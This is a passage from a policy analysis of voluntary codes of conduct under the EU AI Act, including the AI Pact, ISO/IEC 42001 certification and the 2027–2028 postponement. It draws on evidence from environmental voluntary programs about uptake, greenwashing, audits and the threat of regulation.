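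A company that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to describe its product as merely preparatory, much as some American companies kept their share value just below the audit threshold. Voluntary compliance would probably do the most good among systems that fall just outside the requirements, but some of their providers will have deliberately avoided those requirements. Others will be right that their tool is harmless. Nobody can say how large each group is until the classification rules apply.

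### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Those rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The amendment set the current dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by citing delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The two European standards bodies responsible had missed their August 2025 deadline.

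For now, even a company that sells software that screens job applicants meets the high-risk requirements only if it chooses to. A code that a low-risk provider joined today would be gap-filling, since no provider has to follow the requirements yet. It would become a true opt-in code in December 2027, when they start to bind high-risk providers. The delay also weakens the case for volunteering, because a small firm is unlikely to adopt a standard early when the firms it was written for have just been given another 16 months to comply.

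A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the delayed requirements take effect can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Article 95(1) does not cover such a tool, because that paragraph applies only to systems that are not high-risk.

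In Article 95 itself, the adopted amendment replaces only paragraph 4, adding "small mid-caps" (companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized class) to those whose needs the authorities must consider. Other changes probably matter more because they enlarge the group of systems the article is meant for. AI that only assists users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger people. Some AI inside machines and appliances that might have been high-risk will therefore be low-risk.

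### The AI Pact

The lack of an Article 95 code is less surprising given that the article began to apply only in August 2026. The two codes of practice are not substitutes for one, because they help companies meet duties they already have.

The Commission first called for companies interested in the AI Pact in November 2023, and about 700 had come forward by September 2024, according to Kroet. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories that month. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reported more than 230 signatories, within a wider network of 3,265 organisations that could attend webinars and share advice. About 7% of the network had made a pledge. Uptake among companies must have been somewhat higher, because the network also admits universities and charities,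 which had less reason to sign.

#### What the companies pledged

Each company that signed the pledges (EU AI Office, 2024) made three core commitments: to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to map which of its systems would probably be high-risk, and to promote understanding of AI among its staff. It could add others from a longer list that resembles most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, good data, logs, instructions and human oversight. The list has no counterpart to the requirements on technical documentation or on accuracy and security.

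The Pact mainly prepares signatories for rules that will bind them later. Its pledges run only until the matching parts of the Act apply, and most concern systems likely to be high-risk. A company without such systems could still sign, which would be close to what Article 95 is meant to encourage. The Commission has not said how many signatories are in this position.

One core commitment, to promote staff understanding of AI, had little time to make a difference. From February 2025, less than five months after the first companies signed, the Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. Companies that trained staff in 2025 may therefore have done so more because of the law than because of the pledge. The 2026 amendment softened the requirement to a duty to take supporting measures.

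#### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SAP, Airbus, Porsche and Vodafone, but not Meta, Apple, Anthropic or Mistral. By the Commission's count, 63% of signatories are based in the EU and 23% in the United States, and software companies are the largest group, at 37%.

Many signatories had a commercial reason to join. Workday and Beamery sell recruitment software, which is a listed high-risk use, so they would have had to prepare anyway. DEKRA, DNV and the British Standards Institution sell certification, and Credo AI sells software for governing AI. A public commitment to the Act is good advertising for companies that profit from others' compliance. These motives suggest strong self-selection, though they do not make the pledges insincere.

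#### Whether anyone checked

Signatories agreed to report on their progress a year after their commitments were published. By 15 December 2025 the AI Office had received 105 reports. Signatories that had not reported were not necessarily late, since many had joined during the year. No independent body checked the reports, and companies had promised only "best efforts", often "to the extent feasible". Such promises are as hard to enforce as those in the vaguer frontier safety frameworks.

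The European Commission said that all signatories of the AI Pact had begun internal work on its three core commitments, although it had reports from fewer than half of them at the time. It also said that companies had run training programmes, adapted their existing privacy procedures and helped smaller firms with advice and tools. Some of this probably happened because of the Pact, but the Commission published no figures for similar companies outside it, so nobody can estimate how much the Pact added.

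The Pact, which was meant to encourage early compliance, may have influenced the law more than it influenced companies. Signatories told the AI Office about the cost of compliance and the lack of standards, and the Commission says this feedback contributed to its proposal for the 2026 amendment, which relaxes the rules.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the method of ISO 14001 to the risks of an organisation's AI systems, and outside auditors can certify companies to it in the same way. Companies can adopt the standard whatever the risk class of their AI systems. It appeared in December 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and does not follow the Act's requirements article by article.

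Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have both announced certificates, but it is unclear how many firms hold one. Even a total would not show how many providers of low-risk systems are certified, because a certificate covers an organisation's management of AI and could belong to a bank with high-risk credit scoring or to a maker of spam filters.

Certification could address one weakness of Article 95, that customers cannot see whether a provider has kept its commitments. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, point out that outsiders cannot observe some qualities of a product however long they use it. A restaurant that uses an AI system to plan shifts can notice a bad rota, but it cannot tell whether the provider tested the system for bias. An auditor with access to the provider's records can check this.

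The certificate's value depends on how the audit works. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and real consequences for companies that fail. They also cite evidence that companies with higher revenues put standards into practice more fully because they can afford to. This is discouraging for a ten-person firm, which would pay for an audit that neither the law nor its customers require.

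Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Only the harmonised standards that European bodies are writing for the Act will do that, and companies with no duty to comply don't need the presumption.

### Two reasons to expect volunteers

The EU had earlier considered a stronger incentive than codes of conduct. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission proposed a voluntary quality label for AI that was not high-risk. Companies that chose to use the label would have had to meet the requirements. In 2021 the Commission considered a labelling scheme as one option for the law, but instead proposed binding requirements for high-risk systems and codes of conduct for the rest. The codes were also voluntary, but they had no visible label and would not bind the companies that adopted them.

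The codes are based on the idea that responsible companies benefit from publicizing their conduct. According to the Act's preamble, building low-risk systems to the high-risk requirements may lead to wider use of trustworthy AI. Mökander and colleagues make a commercial argument, comparing such commitments to nutritional labels on food, which can help with marketing and public relations. They add that even video games and spam filters might be better products if their makers met the requirements on data quality and robustness. The commercial argument is plausible for products whose buyers worry about AI, but less convincing for spam filters, which users mostly judge by how much spam they receive.

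A rival explanation is that companies extend EU rules on their own, without a code, because one product line is cheaper than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor, called the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the proposed AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A company that has built a compliant system for Europe may sell the same system elsewhere, because a separate version would mean changing the design early and maintaining two sets of software. They thought this likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and for requirements such as record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

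Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast concerns markets outside Europe, but the same logic might apply to low-risk products inside it. If the ten-person company sold both versions of its planner, it would probably build them on the same code. It would have to add logs and security for the ranking version, and removing them from the simple one would take work and save little. But it could write the technical file for the ranking version only. The savings from sharing code should therefore extend the engineering requirements much further than the paperwork.

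It also applies only to companies that sell something high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would be high-risk under the proposed Act. Large software companies will often have both high-risk and low-risk products, but a firm that makes only a writing tool has no compliant product to copy. A code would matter most for firms like that, but they have the least reason to join one.

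Neither account has been tested, because the high-risk requirements do not yet bind anyone. The rival account also makes a code's effects harder to study. If large companies have already built logging and security into all their products when they sign a code, the code will appear to have caused changes that the binding rule caused.

### The evaluation due in 2028

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate the impact of the voluntary codes by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. The 2026 amendment kept this date but moved the start dates of the rules the codes are supposed to extend. The first evaluation is therefore due eight months after those rules start to bind the listed uses, and on the day they start to bind AI in regulated products. The Commission will have no codes to evaluate unless someone writes one soon.

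Even if a code appears, nobody will know how many firms could have joined, because low-risk providers generally do not have to register their systems. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) are an exception, since their systems will be in the EU database. The Commission could use the database to invite these providers to join and compare those that do with any that decline.

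## What separated real uptake from greenwashing

In the nine cases, the number of signatories, which sponsors of voluntary codes usually count, was a poor guide to what members did. The High Production Volume Challenge had the highest recorded uptake, but it also produced one of the clearest examples of greenwashing, when the chemical industry's association counted about a thousand unfinished data sets as complete. In the table, "penalty" means a penalty for breaking the commitment, and "outside data" means results figures from a source members did not control.

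| Case | Type of extension | Uptake or coverage | Additional effect | Regulatory threat | Independent checking | Penalty | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Beyond compliance, partly gap-filling | 13% of companies, 62% of releases | Probably modest; estimates from 0 to 66% | Yes, new air pollution rules | None | None | Yes |
| Responsible Care | Beyond compliance, partly gap-filling at first | About 9% of firms, perhaps four fifths of toxic air pollution | None on releases; perhaps fewer accidents | Yes, at the start | Compulsory audits from 2005 | Expulsion, never used | Yes |
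| ISO 14001 | Beyond compliance, gap-filling in some countries | 676,232 certificates; share not known | Better legal compliance; mixed on emissions | Not specific to the code | Yes | Loss of certificate | In a minority of studies |
| Chemicals and nanomaterials | Opt-in, partly gap-filling | 88% of chemicals; about 10% of nanomaterials | Much more published data, few new tests | Yes for chemicals, none comparable for nanomaterials | EPA review | None for late data | Partly |
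| European privacy rules | Opt-in | More than 3,700 firms; share not known | Not known | None | Mostly of documents | FTC action | No |
| Small companies (US audit rule) | Opt-in without a code | 1% to 7% | Little or none | Until 2010 | Yes, by the auditor | None | Partly |
| Frontier AI commitments | Gap-filling | 16 and 20 companies | Some published frameworks; otherwise not known | Weak | None required | None in the text | No |
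| EU code for general-purpose AI | Help with binding duties, one opt-in clause | 22 companies; share not known | Not known | The law already binds | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Very little |
| EU codes for low-risk AI | Opt-in | No code yet; over 230 in the AI Pact | Not known | None | None required | None | No |

Researchers could estimate an additional effect with some confidence only where a law already required firms to report. Nobody has comparable data for the privacy schemes or the AI codes, so their effect, if any, is unknown.

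The nine cases also differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. The Challenge had a regulatory threat that the nanomaterials program lacked, but it also involved larger firms and a complete list of eligible chemicals. Studies that cover more programs, or compare plants within one program, better separate the possible causes.

### Small effects across many programs

Reviews of voluntary environmental programs mostly find small effects. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer summarise case studies of seven prominent programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, and conclude that such programs probably cut pollution by no more than 5% below a credible baseline.

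Resources for the Future's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* reports effects ranging from zero to 28% across seven programs. The largest was for 33/50, the only program that did not concern energy or climate. The other six all had effects below 10%, typically nearer 5%. Companies already pay for the fuel they burn, so they had probably made many of the easy savings, while few had given much attention to toxic releases before 1990.

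Some of these programs achieved almost nothing. Members of Climate Wise, an EPA program on greenhouse gases, used about as much fuel as similar companies and slightly more electricity, a difference that disappeared after two years. German cement makers improved their fuel efficiency under a voluntary pledge at about the same rate as in the previous two decades.

Coglianese and Nash similarly concluded in 2016 that the effects studies detected were generally small, and that programs worked best when the government could verify members' claims and a mandatory rule was a real possibility. Both conditions are often used to explain success, but the evidence for them is uneven.

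### The threat of a law

The economists Segerson and Miceli modelled how firms respond to a possible law. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The company expects to lose $4 million, so it gains from any voluntary deal that costs less and removes the threat. As the chance of a law grows, the company will agree to do more. The deal may still protect the environment less than the law would.

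One direct test is the Strategic Goals Program, which the EPA and four trade associations launched at the end of 1997 for metal finishers, the firms that plate and coat metal parts. Members promised to meet seven targets by 2002, such as halving the metals they released to air and water. The EPA had proposed binding limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995, and proposed stricter ones in 2001.

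Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 program members with 134 other plants that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Over the whole period, joining had no significant effect on air emissions. Plants that reduced the share of their emissions subject to the proposed rule also cut their total emissions more, whether or not they had joined. Brouhle and colleagues conclude that the threat of regulation accounted for much of the reduction and that the program alone could not replace it.

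The study's measure of the threat has a weakness. A plant that cut the chemicals named in the proposed rule for any reason, such as a cheaper substitute, would lower both those chemicals' share of its emissions and its total emissions. The two figures would therefore tend to move together even if managers had ignored the rule. The study also had no comparison group of plants that faced no threat. The threat is a plausible cause of the cuts, but the study does not prove it.

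The program may have reduced emissions in its later years. Members made smaller cuts than similar non-members up to about 2000 and larger ones afterwards, when the EPA had proposed stricter limits. They may have wanted to show the agency that a rule was unnecessary, or the program's technical advice may have taken time to help. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because the estimates, taken literally, imply that membership raised a plant's emissions about sevenfold relative to other plants in the early years and cut them by about 95% in the later ones.

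#### An invitation as a warning

Ohio's Tox-Minus program made no explicit threat, but its letters told 100 large emitters that the state was watching them. Griffiths and colleagues found that invited plants, whether or not they joined, cut more pounds of air emissions than comparable plants that received no letter. They suggest that even companies that declined read the letter as a warning.

In percentage terms, though, the invitation made no significant difference. Ohio had invited its largest emitters, and a 50% cut at a large plant removes far more pounds than a 50% cut at a small one. The invited plants may simply have followed the general trend. From 2003 to 2012, average air emissions fell by 69% at member plants, 56% at matched non-members and 63% at all non-members in the sample.

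Joining had a clearer effect on pollutants that the Clean Air Act regulates. Members cut these pollutants more than non-members did in both pounds and percentages, although the percentage result passed only a lenient statistical test. If the effect is real, the voluntary program added most where binding rules already applied.

#### Where the threat was not enough

A credible threat often brings in members, as it did for the Challenge, but it does not ensure that they keep their promises. By mid-2007, Challenge sponsors had delivered final data for only about half of their chemicals. Responsible Care began partly to avoid regulation, and its members' releases fell no faster than those of other chemical firms. Even the EU's binding duties did not make OpenAI report its RubyGems incident.

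### Firms that inspectors already visit

A firm that expects an inspection has more to lose if its promise turns out to be false. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants that had committed to policing their own compliance with the law. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

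That last result qualifies the theory that threats work. A company that signs because an agency has just threatened it may care more about signing than improving. General surveillance does not distort the choice to join in this way, but it still raises the risk of being caught. The two theories are therefore compatible, and together they imply that a sponsor should keep inspecting all firms but avoid demanding signatures from those in trouble.

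Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records, which have the most to improve, were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

Evidence from metal finishers supports the link between inspections and conduct. Plants with more hazardous waste inspections in 1995 and 1996 cut emissions more over the following years in most versions of the analysis. Griffiths and colleagues report that some studies of 33/50 also found that companies with earlier inspections were more likely to join and to cut their releases. But Brouhle and colleagues cite research by Anton and others in which regulatory pressure influenced the kind of environmental management system a company adopted and had no direct effect on its emissions.

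This is discouraging for opt-in codes, because firms exempt from a law are usually exempt from inspection under it too. Nobody has run a comparable test on exempt firms, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Audits and expulsion

If members can shirk unnoticed, a code attracts firms that want its label without the cost of complying. Outside audits and expulsion should deter them. Nash's comparison of four American trade-association codes shows how differently associations used these tools around 2000.

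| Code | Was it compulsory for the association's members? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Textile manufacturers | No, about a third took part | None |
| Forest and paper companies | Yes | Optional |
| Chemical manufacturers (Responsible Care) | Yes | Optional |
| Chemical distributors | Yes | Compulsory |

The distributors' association, unlike the chemical manufacturers', had a record of ending memberships to enforce its code. It suspended several companies for missing a deadline in 1992, though all later complied and returned. It ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused a review of their written policies, and nine more after it introduced compulsory site visits in 1998. The association did not publish the names, which spared these companies public embarrassment.

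The association could be strict because a company that left would still have faced audits by its suppliers, the chemical manufacturers. Trade associations usually have less power, since they depend on fees from the firms they would have to punish.

Nash found no study of whether the distributors' stricter code led to fewer spills or lower emissions. This case shows that an association can enforce a code, but not that enforcement improves results. Studies of Responsible Care found that its compulsory audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

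Those audits, like ISO 14001 audits, covered management systems, not results. The best evidence for ISO 14001 concerns legal compliance. Audits seem to help members do what auditors check. They are less useful when a sponsor hopes better procedures will produce an outcome that no one has specified.

### Targets that outsiders can check

*Study* (2008), a report in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*, describes how Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007. They counted only objective changes, such as less pollution or less time out of compliance, and found that voluntary programs fell short of expectations. Darnall's explanation was that members may meet a program's requirements while outside companies set themselves stronger goals, and that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance.

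In Ohio, 57% of Tox-Minus members set their goal as a percentage cut, and these members appeared to reduce emissions more than those that chose other kinds of goals. The group was too small for a proper test, and companies that already planned large cuts may have been more willing to name a figure.

A precise target adds nothing if companies would have met it anyway. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) cites the German industry's pledge to cut energy consumption by 20% by 2005. The pledge required improvements of 1.3% a year, but the industry had achieved 2.3% a year from 1970 to 1993. An early baseline can also make a program look more effective than it was. The GAO found that 40% of the reductions the EPA counted towards the 33/50 goals took place before the program existed, and that non-members made a quarter of the reductions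 counted.

The metal finishers' program let its members count cuts made since 1992, five years before the program began. But companies with large earlier cuts were no more likely to join, so generous baselines do not always attract firms looking for easy credit.

Precise promises mainly help outsiders tell whether a member has kept its word. Anyone could see which Seoul signatories had failed to publish a safety framework, but researchers had to debate what Meta's promise to protect children required. Precision therefore makes greenwashing easier to expose, but it changes conduct only if the target exceeds what members were already on track to do and someone acts when they miss it.

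### Rewards that only members receive

The club theory behind ISO 14001 predicts that firms will do extra work if membership brings a benefit that outsiders cannot share. The seven programs in Morgenstern and Pizer's review suggest that such benefits mainly increase uptake. Programs with strong incentives had only slightly larger effects on each member, but some of them enrolled almost every eligible firm.

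Britain combined voluntary climate agreements with an energy tax and emissions trading. The agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all that were eligible, and almost 44% of the country's industrial emissions. If members cut their emissions by the typical 5%, the agreements would have reduced industrial emissions by about 2%. A program with the same effect on each member but a tenth of the coverage would have reduced them by about 0.2%.

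Denmark tied its reward more closely to conduct than Safe Harbor did. Energy-intensive companies could recover nearly all of a green tax if they signed an agreement, completed a verified energy audit and, within three years, made every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that failed to do so had to repay the rebate. Studies found reductions of 2% to 8%, though the highest figure came from a small sample. Safe Harbor gave companies access to European data as soon as they appeared on the list, before anyone had checked how they handled data.

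Valuable rewards also mean the sponsor has to keep undeserving firms out. Performance Track offered members lighter hazardous waste rules and fewer inspections in return for several commitments beyond the law. It stayed small and still admitted some poor performers. Strict screening may leave a sponsor with few members, but loosening it may reward the wrong firms.

Free advice can reward firms when it uncovers savings. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, looked for cheap ways to cut toxic emissions at Dow Chemical's plant in Midland, Michigan. Those emissions fell by 37% and the company saved $5.6 million a year. But the metal finishers' program also offered free audits, workshops and interns to help with its paperwork, and its members did no better over the whole period.

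### A few large firms

The program for metal finishers also missed the largest polluters. By 2002 it had 550 members in an industry of about 3,400 plants, or roughly 16%, a higher uptake than 33/50 had. But members made up a third of the plants that Brouhle and colleagues studied and produced only 22% of the group's air emissions in 1996. The dirtiest fifth of the non-member plants, about 27 of them, produced 77%.

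The EPA avoided this problem in 33/50 by concentrating on the largest emitters, and Ohio did the same by limiting its invitations to 100 plants. Recruiting a few dozen more of the right metal finishers would have raised coverage far more than signing up hundreds of small shops.

But a code may add less to what large companies do, because they are more likely to have environmental staff and plans of their own. Among the metal finishers, plants with more employees made smaller cuts. High coverage raises a code's possible effect, but Responsible Care had high coverage and still failed to reduce releases.

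### Why joining and changing have different causes

Some factors that lead a firm to join a code don't affect what it does afterwards, and others have opposite effects on joining and on later behaviour. The metal finishers provide the clearest comparison, because Brouhle and colleagues analysed both decisions for the same plants.

| Characteristic of the plant | Chance of joining | Emissions by 2002–03 |
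|---|---|---|
| Member of the trade association | 33 to 38 points higher | Smaller cuts |
| Densely populated area | Higher | No clear difference |
| Higher emissions in 1996 | No clear difference | Larger cuts |
| More employees | No clear difference | Smaller cuts |
| Past fines | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| More inspections | Not tested | Larger cuts in most versions |

The trade association helped design the program and advertised it to its members, so 80% of participating plants belonged to the association, compared with 35% of other plants. Yet association members cut their emissions less. They may have joined the program because their association asked them to, without planning to change. Plants were also more likely to join in states where people gave more money to environmental groups, but a rise in those donations did not lead to larger cuts.

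A firm's reason for joining may therefore predict its later conduct better than the fact that it joined. Griffiths and colleagues summarise Delmas and Keller's study of which members of WasteWise, an EPA program on solid waste, sent in their annual reports. Companies were more likely to report if they had a committed chief executive, or if they wanted to learn how to reduce waste or to improve relations with the EPA. Companies that had joined late, or because it was free, were less likely to report. Reporting is only a weak sign of effort, but nobody had the data on non-members needed to measure waste itself.

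Trade associations, publicity and invitations can quickly bring firms into a voluntary code, but regulators' attention and a plant's ability to cut pollution cheaply seem to have more effect on how firms behave.

### Codes that change a whole industry

If a code's advice spreads to non-members, comparing them with members understates the code's success. Members should then pull ahead at first, and non-members should catch up later. Among the metal finishers, members instead lagged early and gained later. Griffiths and colleagues looked for an early lead in Ohio year by year and found none. Spillovers are still possible in both programs, but neither showed the expected pattern.

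A better test compares places with and without a program, because it includes any effect on non-members. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study by Bui and Kapon (2012) that did this for state pollution prevention programs. The average plant's annual toxic releases were 10% to 15% lower in states with such programs. Spillovers could explain why this is more than Morgenstern and Pizer's typical 5%, but so could stricter regulation or more public concern in the states that chose to run programs.

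Codes can also spread to firms in other industries through trade. Responsible Care members, for example, audited their carriers, and several that Howard and colleagues interviewed also trained their distributors. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, because these companies can take their business elsewhere. A study of emissions at the manufacturers' own plants would miss any resulting improvement among carriers and distributors.

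The objection is therefore sound in principle, but it does not show that every disappointing result was a success. A sponsor that claims an industry-wide effect needs a comparison group outside the industry or the region, and few sponsors have provided one.

### Codes that hold off a stronger law

A code can also do harm if it makes a stronger law less likely. Suppose a code would cut an industry's pollution by 6% and a law would cut it by 40%. If the code lowers the chance of the law passing by 15 percentage points, the expected loss is 15% of 40%, or 6%, which cancels the gain. A code with a small effect can therefore do more harm than good, even if every member keeps its promise.

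There is good evidence that firms try to prevent laws in this way. In the European Commission's survey, most industry respondents named this as the main benefit of voluntary agreements. Brouhle and colleagues also cite research by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who found that companies cut toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups and the threat of regulation was therefore greater. The public may benefit from these cuts even if companies make them for political reasons.

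There is much less evidence that codes succeed in stopping laws. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the binding wastewater rule, and their trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation". The EPA had argued against an exemption two years earlier, but it gave cost as its reason for granting one, since its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent finishing shops. Brouhle and colleagues do not show that the voluntary program influenced the decision.

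In other cases, binding law followed the voluntary commitments. Laws came to cover most of Responsible Care's requirements, and California made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had promised them at Seoul. The influence of the EU's AI Pact is harder to judge. Its signatories' complaints about cost and missing standards contributed to the amendment that postponed and relaxed parts of the AI Act, but companies could have made the same complaints without a pact.

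Whether a code displaced a law is even harder to settle than its effect on members, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the code. Morgenstern and Pizer consider voluntary programs most useful when mandatory action seems premature or lacks political support. A law is unlikely in those circumstances, so the code has little to displace, but firms also have less reason to join.
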